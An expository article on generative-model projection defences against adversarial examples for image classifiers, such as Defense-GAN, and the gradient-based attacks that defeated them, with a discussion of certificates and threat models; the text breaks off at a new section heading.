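# Generative-model projection defences against adversarial inputs and their provable guarantees

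## Adversarial inputs, generative models and what counts as a certificate

An image classifier assigns a label to an image, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a neural network mislabel an image by adding a change that people can hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation.

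Projection defences are one family of responses that use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images resembling its training data. The defence replaces each incoming image with the most similar image the model can produce, then passes this substitute to the classifier. Ideally, the substitute keeps the content of the picture and loses the perturbation. Several of these defences come with theorems. A theorem about an idealised generator can be mistaken for one about the deployed classifier, but only a theorem about the deployed classifier limits what an attacker can do to it.

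### Measuring a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of n numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so n = 784, and each pixel has a value between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is another list of 784 numbers, and the attacker submits x + δ in place of the clean image x.

There are three common ways to measure δ. Its ℓ0 size is the number of pixels that change, its ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, and its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel. Suppose an attacker flips three pixels from 0 to 1. The ℓ0 size is 3, the ℓ2 size is √(1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.73, and the ℓ∞ size is 1. Spreading a change over the whole image gives a very different profile:

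| Change to a 784-pixel image | ℓ0 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels go from 0 to 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.25 | 784 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Every pixel shifts by 1/255 | 784 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

The last row is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave a photograph by altering each entry by the equivalent of one such step. On MNIST they shifted pixels by 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people, and a simple classifier then got 99.9% of the test images wrong.

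They explain this with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With ε = 0.25, n = 784 and weights of size 0.05, the score moves by 9.8. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.35. So a network can be steady under random noise and still fail badly under a chosen perturbation.

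The strength of a guarantee also depends on how the perturbation is measured. A shift of ε in each of an image's n pixel values has ℓ2 size ε√n, so a guarantee up to ℓ2 size 1 covers such shifts only up to 1/√n per value. For MNIST that limit is 0.036. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, it is 0.0026, less than one 8-bit step.

### What the attacker knows and does

A defence needs a threat model, which states what kind of attacker it is meant to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The threat model usually limits how much the attacker can change the input, using one of the three measures of size.

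A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker knows none of these, but can often submit images and see the predicted labels. That may be enough to train a substitute network and create adversarial examples against it, which frequently fool the original network too. *Keep It Real* (2025) defines an intermediate, grey-box attacker who can run the defence but cannot compute gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the full method, as cryptographers do, but they allow the defender to keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

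*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defence is fully specified and exploits knowledge of it. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because an evaluator with access to every weight may still run a standard attack that suits the defence poorly. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

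Most strong attacks follow gradients. Training a classifier requires a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the network does badly on image x with true label y. The attacker differentiates J with respect to the pixels to find how to change each one to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes the image in a single step, by δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)). Iterative versions, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps and clip the total change to ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that iterative attacks do better than the single step. Their own attack instead minimises the size of δ plus a penalty that falls as the image approaches misclassification.

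Gradient-based attacks need a usable gradient through the whole system, including the defence. A defence can make this gradient unusable without removing any adversarial examples, a failure known as gradient masking. Projection is an obvious candidate for gradient masking because it involves an inner search.

### Generative models and their range

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and others introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), consists of two networks. The generator G turns a short list of k random numbers into an image. The discriminator estimates whether a given image came from the training data or from G. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and G better at producing images that the discriminator misjudges. After training, G makes images without the discriminator, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains.

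Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder maps an image to a distribution over short codes, and its decoder maps a code back to an image. A plain autoencoder can leave large empty regions between codes, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Training a variational autoencoder favours accurate reconstruction and also spreads the codes out to avoid these regions.

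In both cases the short list of numbers is the latent code z. Arjovsky and Bottou point out in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) that a GAN's generator and an autoencoder's decoder have much the same architecture and differ mainly in training. A theorem that depends only on the layers of G therefore applies to either.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a diffusion model by specifying a process that gradually turns data into noise, then training a network to run it backwards. In the common version set out in *Diffusion Models* (2025), each step scales the image down slightly, by a factor of √(1 − βₜ), and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₜ. Every intermediate stage has as many numbers as the image itself. Because there is no short code, a defence built on a diffusion model cleans the image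 by adding noise and removing it again, which is purification but not projection in the strict sense.

The range of G is the set of all images G(z). When k is much smaller than n, this set is extremely thin. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems*, Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues (2022) give a simple example with k = 1 and n = 2, where the function G(z) = (sin z, cos z) traces the unit circle. The circle has no area, so a point dropped at random on the plane has zero probability of landing on it. For MNIST, they suggest k might be in the tens, while n is 784. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, for networks with standard layers, the range lies inside a countable union of surfaces of dimension at most k, so it has zero volume whenever k is less than n.

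Real images appear to have a similar structure. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet photographs, each made up of 150,528 numbers, have an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites an estimate of 7 to 13 for MNIST.

### The projection step

Given an input x, the defence finds the code z* that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂ and classifies G(z*) in place of x. The search for z* is also called GAN inversion. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), approximates z* by gradient descent from several random starting codes.

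In the circle example, projection erases a perturbation that leaves the range but keeps nearly all of an equally large one that runs along it. Adding (0.3, 0) to the clean point (1, 0) pushes it straight outwards, and the nearest point on the circle is (1, 0) again. Adding (0, 0.3) instead, which has the same ℓ2 size of 0.3, gives (1, 0.3). The nearest point on the circle is then roughly (0.96, 0.29), still 0.29 away from the clean point.

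In high dimensions, projecting onto the range of G removes most random noise. If the range near x is close to a flat surface of dimension 20 in a space of 784, then only about √(20/784), or 16%, of the length of a random perturbation lies along the surface. An attacker who knows G can instead put the whole perturbation along it.

### Three different claims

F denotes the complete deployed system, from the incoming image through the search and the generator to the final label. Papers on these defences make three kinds of claim about F or its parts, and readers often confuse them.

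The most common measure is robust accuracy. An evaluator takes labelled test images, runs an attack on each within the size limit, and reports the share that F still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that F(x + δ) is wrong for some δ within the limit, but a failed attack shows only that the δ it found does not work. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of true robustness, and it is sometimes far too high.

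Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off thresholds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it had 50% accuracy against the attack its designers used, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% at the same limit with a better attack on the same kind of model. Running several dissimilar attacks, and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail, makes the evaluation somewhat more reliable. AutoAttack, a popular benchmark described in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), bundles four attacks with fixed settings for this purpose. The evaluator needs the true labels and access to F. The result is a percentage for a test set under particular attacks, and does not establish whether the model is robust on any new image.

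A recovery guarantee is a theorem that, for every clean image x that meets stated conditions and every perturbation δ of a stated kind, the reconstruction x̂ computed from x + δ satisfies ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ B. Scarlett and colleagues give typical versions, in which B is a constant times either the size of the noise or the distance from x to the nearest image in the assumed set.

Such a statement does not involve the classifier, so it guarantees a label only if the classifier also gives the same label to every image within distance B of x. Applying the theorem to a real input also requires knowing the constants for the trained generator, the kind and size of the perturbation, whether the search reached the minimum that the theorem assumes, and the representation error η, which is the distance from the clean image to the generator's range. The defender cannot measure η directly because they never have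 the clean image. If the attacker keeps to an ℓ2 limit of ε, the triangle inequality shows that η is at most ε plus the distance from the received image to the best G(z) found, though this bound may be too loose to be useful.

Only a certificate concerns the label the deployed system gives. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as a yes-or-no rule. If the rule returns yes for input x at radius r, then F(x̃) = F(x) for every x̃ within distance r of x. The rule must be sound, meaning that every yes is correct, but it need not be complete, so a no does not prove that an attack exists. The certified radius is the largest radius at which the rule returns yes.

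The rule applies to the received image. Suppose that image has a certificate at radius r and the attacker moved the clean image by no more than r. Distance is the same in both directions, so the clean image lies inside the certified ball and the system F gives it the same label. Applying the rule requires only the received image, F and the attacker's limit, not η or the clean image.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) divides certification methods into exact methods, which propagate bounds through the network layer by layer, and high-probability methods. The main high-probability method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority label. It works with almost any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier, but it requires a great many runs and leaves a small stated chance of error.

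Cullen and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the word "certificate". A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but it does not establish that the present label is right or that the input is clean. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on every image, yet it would be useless. When Zargarbashi and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.14, 70.06% of images were certified, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled. About 14% of the images therefore had a valid certificate for a wrong label.

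Some recent guarantees are weaker than this definition requires. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network to one by guaranteeing that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has flipped their label. They call this a marginal guarantee, as opposed to a pointwise one. It may well be a sensible choice for a busy system, but it proves nothing about any single image, so it is not a certificate in the sense used here.

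On a fixed test set, the share of images that are both correctly labelled and certified at a given radius is a lower bound on the true robust share. Robust accuracy under any attack limited to that radius is an upper bound. Where the true share lies between the two is unknown. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover only the examples checked, so each new image needs its own proof.

### What has to hold for projection to work

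A projection defence protects a particular image if four assumptions hold together.

1. Clean images lie near the range of the generator. Samangouei and colleagues appeal to a result that the average distance tends to zero for a generator with enough capacity whose training converges to the true distribution. Practice falls short of that. Arjovsky and Bottou argue that two thin surfaces in a large space almost never coincide over any substantial part, so a typical real image will lie at least slightly off the range. They also froze a trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, even when the generated images looked very good. What matters is how large η is, since a large one damages accuracy on clean images before any attacker turns up.

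2. The defence really computes the projection. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, showed that for a generator with one layer it is easy to find a code that reproduces a given output exactly. For four layers, merely deciding whether such a code exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They did find a fast method that works with high probability when the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, but training does not produce random weights. Gradient descent can stop at a code that is only locally best. In 2019 it took several minutes on average for one MNIST image, sometimes with restarts. A theorem about the nearest point in the range need not hold for the point where the search happened to stop.

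3. The classifier is right on the range near the clean image. This cannot be true over the whole range. A GAN's generator is continuous and its codes form one connected space, so its range is connected as well. If the classifier calls some of the range "3" and some of it "8", then somewhere on the range there are two images, as close together as one likes, with different labels. An exact projection leaves both of them as they are. Whether any such pair sits close to a given clean image depends on the classifier, and the thinness of the range does not rule it out.

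4. The attacker keeps to the stated size limit. Carlini and colleagues call limits of this kind a highly limited model of real threats, though a useful one, because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A slight rotation of the image can be a large change in all three measures while a person barely notices it. The limit also has to be in the right measure. A guarantee against changes to any three pixels gives no protection when every pixel shifts by 1/255, even though the ℓ2 size of that shift is about a sixteenth of that of three flipped pixels.

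## Defense-GAN and the attacks that defeated it

Samangouei and colleagues presented Defense-GAN at ICLR 2018. In the original tests, a handwritten-digit classifier with the defence kept about 99% accuracy under attacks that reduced its accuracy to between 14% and 22% without it. By July 2019, an attack designed for Defense-GAN had cut the defence's accuracy to 3%.

### Two earlier defences

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) had already put an autoencoder in front of a classifier. They trained it only on clean images, so that a lightly perturbed digit would come out looking more like an ordinary one. Separate detectors rejected any image too far from the training data to repair. On MNIST this gave more than 99% accuracy against nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Meng and Chen themselves reported zero accuracy against an attacker who knew both. They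 proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each input, which raised accuracy to 80% if the attacker did not know which one was in use. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then bypassed MagNet more than 99% of the time with only slightly larger perturbations, using adversarial images that transferred from one network to another.

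PixelDefend, by Song, Kim and colleagues (2017), uses a PixelCNN, a generative model with no latent code. For each colour value in an image, the PixelCNN assigns a probability to each of the 256 possibilities, based on the values before it. PixelDefend works through the image row by row and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. Later predictions are based on the replaced values. The output is a nearby image that should have a higher probability under the model, and it need not lie on a low-dimensional surface.

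### The algorithm

Defense-GAN keeps the thin surface and replaces MagNet's single pass through an autoencoder with a search.

1. The defender trains a Wasserstein GAN on clean images, without using their labels. In this variant the second network D gives each image a score, and training revolves around the gap between the average score of real images and that of generated ones, E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]. D learns to widen the gap and G learns to close it. Samangouei and colleagues chose this variant because it trains more stably than the original GAN.
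2. When an image x arrives, the defence draws R latent codes at random.
3. From each code it takes L steps of gradient descent on the squared error ‖G(z) − x‖₂².
4. It keeps the code z* with the smallest error and passes G(z*) to the classifier.
5. It can also raise an alarm if the remaining error ‖G(z*) − x‖₂² exceeds a threshold θ.

The main experiments used L = 200 and R = 10, which took about 0.7 seconds per image on one graphics card of the time. The classifier can learn from the original images or from their reconstructions, and on MNIST the choice made little difference. The procedure does not depend on the type of attack, which was one of its attractions over adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made by a particular attack.

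The alarm in step 5 relies on clean images lying closer to the range than attacked ones. It worked well against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) when L and R were large. When perturbations were very small, it could not catch many attacks without also flagging many clean images.

### What the theory covers

Samangouei and colleagues support the method with two theoretical statements. Their lemma is that a generator is optimal for the Wasserstein objective exactly when its distribution equals that of the real data, except possibly on a set of zero volume. The other statement is the limit result for ideally trained generators, which comes from their own earlier work. With G_t as the generator after t steps of training, it reads

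E[ min over z of ‖G_t(z) − x‖₂ ] → 0,

where the average runs over clean images x.

The lemma compares two probability densities on the full space of n pixel values, but a generator with a short code has no such density because its range has zero volume. An exception for sets of zero volume would therefore cover the entire range.

The limit result matters more for the defence, but it includes no perturbation δ. It concerns the average distance from clean images to the generator's range, so projection should do little harm to clean accuracy under ideal training. For perturbed images, Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesise that projection will reduce adversarial noise because the noise follows a different distribution from the training images.

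The limit result alone does not imply robustness. A generator that can produce every possible image satisfies the limit perfectly, because its distance to any clean image is zero, yet projection onto its range returns every attacked image unchanged. A useful generator must be able to produce the clean images but not the adversarial ones nearby, and the theory covers only the first requirement.

### The original tests

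Samangouei and colleagues tested several classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Classifier A is a small convolutional network. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew even the random starting codes. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute network, starting from 150 images, and ran FGSM on it.

| Classifier A, FGSM at ε = 0.3 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
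|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.997 | 0.934 |
| White-box attack, no defence | 0.217 | 0.102 |
| White-box attack, Defense-GAN | 0.988 | 0.879 |
| Black-box attack with substitute B, Defense-GAN | 0.931 | 0.586 |
| Black-box attack with substitute E, Defense-GAN | 0.914 | 0.479 |

The stronger ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack did no better against Defense-GAN in the white-box setting. Under this attack, classifier A's accuracy on MNIST was 0.989 with Defense-GAN and 0.141 without it.

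The accuracies in the last three rows of the table are in the wrong order. White-box accuracy should be the lowest, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including training a substitute model. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 88% under the white-box attack and 48% under the black-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among the signs of gradient masking. They also point out that the Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on perturbation size in these tests, yet it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. Without a limit, an attacker could submit a picture of a different digit, so a success rate far below 100% shows that the attack's optimisation failed and is little evidence about the defence.

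It is not entirely clear how the white-box attacks treated the search. Athalye and colleagues describe them as differentiating through all its steps. In *Invert and Defend*, which shares two authors with Defense-GAN, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) write that end-to-end attacks in the Defense-GAN and PixelDefend papers were either absent or unsuccessful because the gradients were hard to compute. On either account, the 0.988 was not a good estimate of robustness.

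The same problem affects the comparison with MagNet, which scored 0.191 on MNIST in the white-box FGSM test, slightly below the undefended classifier. Samangouei and colleagues credited Defense-GAN's advantage to its using a search instead of a feed-forward encoder like MagNet's. But an attacker can easily differentiate through a feed-forward encoder, so at least part of the gap between 0.191 and Defense-GAN's 0.988 may reflect how hard each defence was to differentiate.

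Defense-GAN performed more modestly in the black-box tests, which do not need gradients through the defence. With another convolutional classifier, F, and L = 400, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced accuracy only from 0.986 to 0.931 on MNIST, but from 0.884 to 0.513 on Fashion-MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues note that people also struggle to recognise the clothing at ε = 0.3, so the drop on Fashion-MNIST is partly due to the very large perturbation.

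The Defense-GAN paper also reports how accuracy changed with the number of search steps. With classifier F on MNIST and ten starting codes, 25 steps gave an accuracy of 0.927 on clean images and 0.796 under the black-box attack. With 400 steps, these rose to 0.987 and 0.933. With 1,600 steps, clean accuracy rose to 0.996, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.908. The paper's explanation is that a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial noise along with the digit.

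That fits poorly with the theory, which assumes that the search reaches the minimum. Some of the protection evidently came from stopping early. Using more starting codes, however, helped throughout. With 100 steps, accuracy under attack rose from 0.533 with one starting code to 0.946 with twenty, because a single start often ends at a poor local minimum. The best L depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

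### How the search hides the gradient

Step 3 of the algorithm updates the code by

z_{t+1} = z_t − α∇_z‖G(z_t) − x‖₂²,

where α is the step size. A gradient-based attacker needs to know how the final code moves when the image x moves. Differentiating one step gives

∂z_{t+1}/∂x = (I − αH_t) ∂z_t/∂x + 2αJ_tᵀ,

where J_t is the derivative of G at z_t and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error. Each step multiplies the earlier derivatives by another matrix I − αH_t, so a search of 200 steps multiplies up to 200 of them together. Even slight stretching or shrinking adds up. A factor of 1.1 repeated 200 times comes to about 190 million, and a factor of 0.9 comes to less than a billionth. The computed gradient can be useless to an attacker even though every individual step is differentiable.

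Samangouei and colleagues saw this as a strength and argued that the calculation becomes prohibitive as L grows. Athalye and colleagues reject that kind of reasoning, arguing that a defence is no more robust than another if it merely takes ten times longer to attack.

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built. It can come from an operation with no usable derivative, from randomness at test time, or from a computation so long that gradients vanish or explode. Defense-GAN has such a long computation, and its random starting codes add some randomness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, only in part.

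### Replacing the gradient

Their main tool was backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the cleaning step of a defence and f the classifier behind it. The attacker runs g as it really is, feeds g(x) to f, and computes the gradient of the loss at g(x). The attacker then applies this gradient directly to x, as though g had left the image alone:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f evaluated at g(x).

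The attacker changes x slightly in that direction, runs g again and repeats. The approximation is reasonable because a cleaning step is supposed to return an image much like the one it received. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps than usual. The forward pass must still use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

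With the real g in place, BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. The PixelDefend paper had reported 46% at that limit and had dismissed end-to-end attacks as impractical. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network and found the combination no more robust than the network alone.

For Defense-GAN they first tried reparameterisation, which avoids the search altogether. Suppose the projection is perfect. Then any image already in the range passes through unchanged. The attacker can therefore look for an adversarial image of the form G(z), by minimising

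‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·ℓ(G(z))

over z, where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier approaches a mistake and c sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient passes through the generator and the classifier once each, and never through the search. Athalye and colleagues started from the code nearest to x and took 50,000 steps, which needed less than a minute per image.

The attack found an adversarial image in the generator's range for every input. The average perturbation was 1.46 times the size needed to fool the same classifier with no defence. A perfect version of Defense-GAN has 0% accuracy against this attack. More generator capacity or training would not obviously help, because the attack exploits the classifier's mistakes on images the generator can already produce.

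The deployed Defense-GAN projects images imperfectly, so adversarial images that would have defeated a perfect projection often failed against it. For an adversarial image G(z), the code z has zero error, but the search starts from random codes and usually stops at a different one. The image generated from that code is close to G(z) and may fall on the correct side of the classifier's boundary.

Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with a penalty on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. The attack succeeded on 45% of images, leaving accuracy at 55%. It was unclear whether the remaining accuracy reflected some real robustness or just the limits of the attack. In their conference talk, they listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as an open challenge.

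### The latent-space attack

In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered the challenge by returning to images in the generator's range and allowing for errors in Defense-GAN's search. They looked for an image G(z) that stays misclassified even when Defense-GAN reconstructs it imperfectly.

Their attack maximises, over the latent code z,

E_τ[ 𝓛( C(G(z) + στ/‖τ‖₂), y ) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051.

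C is the classifier and y is the true label of x. The loss 𝓛 is the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for y, so it is positive when the classifier errs. The vector τ is random, and στ/‖τ‖₂ is noise of length σ in the direction of τ. This noise stands in for the gap between G(z) and the image the search returns. At each step the attack draws 100 noise vectors and combines the resulting losses before updating z. An automatically adjusted multiplier enforces the size limit.

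Averaging over randomness in this way is called expectation over transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate the gradient from samples. Athalye and colleagues had used this method against defences that transform each image at random. In the attack on Defense-GAN, the random noise only roughly approximates real search errors, which lie along the range, but the attack still worked.

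Athalye and colleagues had used a version of the defence that took 20,000 gradient steps from 20 starting codes, a hundred times as many steps as in the main experiments of Samangouei and colleagues. The difference could matter because very long searches had already lowered accuracy in the original tests, so Jalal and colleagues tested both versions. Against the long search, noise of length σ = 0.5 reduced accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3%. With the original 200 steps and ten starts, the reconstructions vary much more from one run to the next, so Jalal and colleagues tried six noise lengths between 1 and 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

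Stopping the search early therefore made the attack harder to carry out but barely protected the classifier. The reconstruction-error alarm also does little against this attack, because the attacker's images lie exactly in the generator's range, while a typical clean photograph or digit lies slightly off it. A well-run search would therefore give the adversarial image a smaller error than the clean one.

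Jalal and colleagues also developed a version that searches over pairs of latent codes, and a training method based on it. The 3% and 5% results come from perturbing real test images within the stated limit and do not depend on the pair search or the training method.

### How large the perturbations were

The limit of 0.0051 is easy to misread because Jalal and colleagues call it a perturbation per pixel, which sounds like a shift of about one step in an 8-bit image. Athalye and colleagues add to the confusion by describing their ℓ2 distances as root-mean-square distortion normalised by the number of pixels.

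Each image has 784 (28²) pixels. If 0.0051 were a root-mean-square value, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation would be 0.0051 × 28, or about 0.14. If it is the ℓ2 norm divided by 784, as in the formula and pseudocode of Jalal and colleagues, the norm can reach 0.0051 × 784, or about 4.0, which is 28 times as large.

Athalye and colleagues report one distance in both forms, which shows how they normalised it. The undefended classifier needed an average distortion of 0.0019 normalised, or 1.45 unnormalised. Dividing 1.45 by 784 gives 0.0018, which agrees apart from rounding, while dividing by 28 gives 0.052. The budget was therefore an ℓ2 norm of about 4.0. The smaller reading is also implausible because the attack would then have defeated a defended classifier with a tenth of the change that the undefended one required.

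| Perturbation on MNIST | ℓ2 norm ÷ 784 | ℓ2 norm | Root-mean-square change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average needed to fool the undefended classifier | 0.0019 | 1.45 | 0.052 |
| Average for an attack in the range, with perfect projection | 0.0027 | 2.1 | 0.076 |
| Limit for the 3% and 5% results | 0.0051 | 4.0 | 0.143 |

There is a smaller disagreement over the figure of 0.0051 from the earlier BPDA attack, which Jalal and colleagues call the average and Athalye and colleagues call the maximum among successful attacks. Jalal and colleagues used it as the maximum for their own attack, so their limit was no looser than the earlier attack's on either account.

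A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.0 can flip 16 pixels from black to white, or shift every pixel by one seventh of the full range. This is a substantial change to a small image, but its norm is less than half of what the original FGSM tests allowed, because a shift of 0.3 in all 784 pixels has norm 8.4. The Defense-GAN paper had thus reported high accuracy against perturbations that could be larger in ℓ2 norm than the ones that later defeated the defence.

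The 3% result shows only that Defense-GAN fails against perturbations of norm 4.0, nearly three times the average needed to fool the undefended classifier. It does not give the accuracy at norm 1.5, where Jalal and colleagues tested other classifiers in the same paper. Defense-GAN may well force attackers to make somewhat larger changes than they would need without it.

### A gradient through the search after all

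*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) later showed how to recover a usable gradient from the defence's search. When a search succeeds, only its last few steps contribute much to the derivative. The attack therefore runs the search to its end, takes five steps back uphill, and then descends again while recording how the result depends on the image. Differentiating through only five steps avoids the long product of matrices that the full search would produce. Chen, Xie and Zhu proved that this approximates the true derivative under suitable conditions, including a search that has reached its optimum and a sufficiently small step size. Taking more backward steps captures more terms of the derivative's series expansion.

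The tests covered 100 images in two-class tasks, 3 against 5 on MNIST and aeroplane against horse on CIFAR-10. On both, the attack lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy further than BPDA did at the same distortion. The MNIST results also show how a weak attack can mislead a designer. Pixel values in this study run from −1 to 1, so halving the reported distances puts them on the usual 0-to-1 scale:

| Length of the latent code | Average ℓ2 size, BPDA | Average ℓ2 size, Chen and colleagues |
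|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The stronger attack needs nearly the same perturbation at every code length, but the defence would appear much more robust with shorter codes if tested only with BPDA. Chen and colleagues explain that BPDA works well only when the adversarial image lies near the generator's range, and a generator with a short code can produce fewer images. They suggest that BPDA worked as well as it did for Athalye and colleagues because the generator in that attack had a code of 128 numbers.

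A typical adversarial distance of about 2.8 is consistent with the earlier attacks. It is larger than the 1.45 for Athalye and colleagues' undefended classifier, though the classifiers and tasks differ, and well within the budget of 4.0. Chen and colleagues found in their own experiments that Defense-GAN's protection was comparable to that of adversarial training. These distances are averages over successful attacks, so none is a threshold below which an input is safe.

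Chen and colleagues also found that when the defence failed, many of the reconstructions it passed to the classifier were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. They attributed this to "holes" in the latent space, codes from which the generator makes images unlike anything in its training data. Defense-GAN's search minimises only the distance to the input, so it can settle in such a hole. A penalty that pushed the numbers in z* to look like a typical random draw did not solve the problem. These holes undermine the idea behind the defence more directly than the low accuracies do, because they show that the range of a trained generator contains images that no one would call natural.

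### Beyond small greyscale images

Samangouei and colleagues ran one test on larger pictures, using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They cropped the photographs to 64 × 64 colour pixels and had the classifiers predict gender. Without the defence, four classifiers scored 95% to 97% on clean images. With it, they scored 91% to 93% under white-box FGSM, but only 75% to 82% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The same gradient problem affected these attacks as the ones on MNIST, so the true robustness may be far lower.

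CIFAR-10 was harder, even without an attack. Samangouei and colleagues did not claim that Defense-GAN worked on it. When Lin and colleagues later projected clean CIFAR-10 images using a fairly simple generator and 200 steps of direct gradient descent, a previously trained classifier recognised only 44% of the reconstructions. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. The networks differ, but projection had already reduced accuracy below that level before any attack.

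Lin and colleagues also criticised Defense-GAN as slow and poorly suited to deeper generators, and said it needed retuning for every dataset and generator. They trained a second network, an inverter, to predict an image's latent code in one pass, and used the prediction as the starting point for a shorter search. The inverter learns only from the generator's outputs, for which the correct codes are known. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the method raised accuracy from 44% to 59%. They also reported better results than Defense-GAN under attack, including some resistance to BPDA. Chen and colleagues list this version among the defences their attack applies to, but did not test it.

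Lin and colleagues showed that the inverter is equally useful to an attacker. Because it is an ordinary feed-forward network, an attacker can replace the search with it and differentiate through the inverter, the generator and the classifier.

The CIFAR-10 comparison also gives a reason to question whether projection should minimise mean squared error. Direct gradient descent produced the closest reconstructions, with an error of 0.03, but the classifier recognised only 44% of them. The inverter followed by 200 steps of search had an error of 0.08, and the classifier recognised 59% of its reconstructions. The nearest image a search can find in the generator's range may keep a photograph's colours and outlines but lose the features the classifier needs to recognise its subject.

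## What closeness to the generator's range guarantees against small ℓ2 changes

The attacks on Defense-GAN exploited the classifier's mistakes on images the generator can produce. Projection can still provide a guarantee against small ℓ2 changes, and the proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. The size of the changes it covers depends on the distance between differently labelled images in the generator's range, which is hard to establish for a trained generator.

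### Invert and classify

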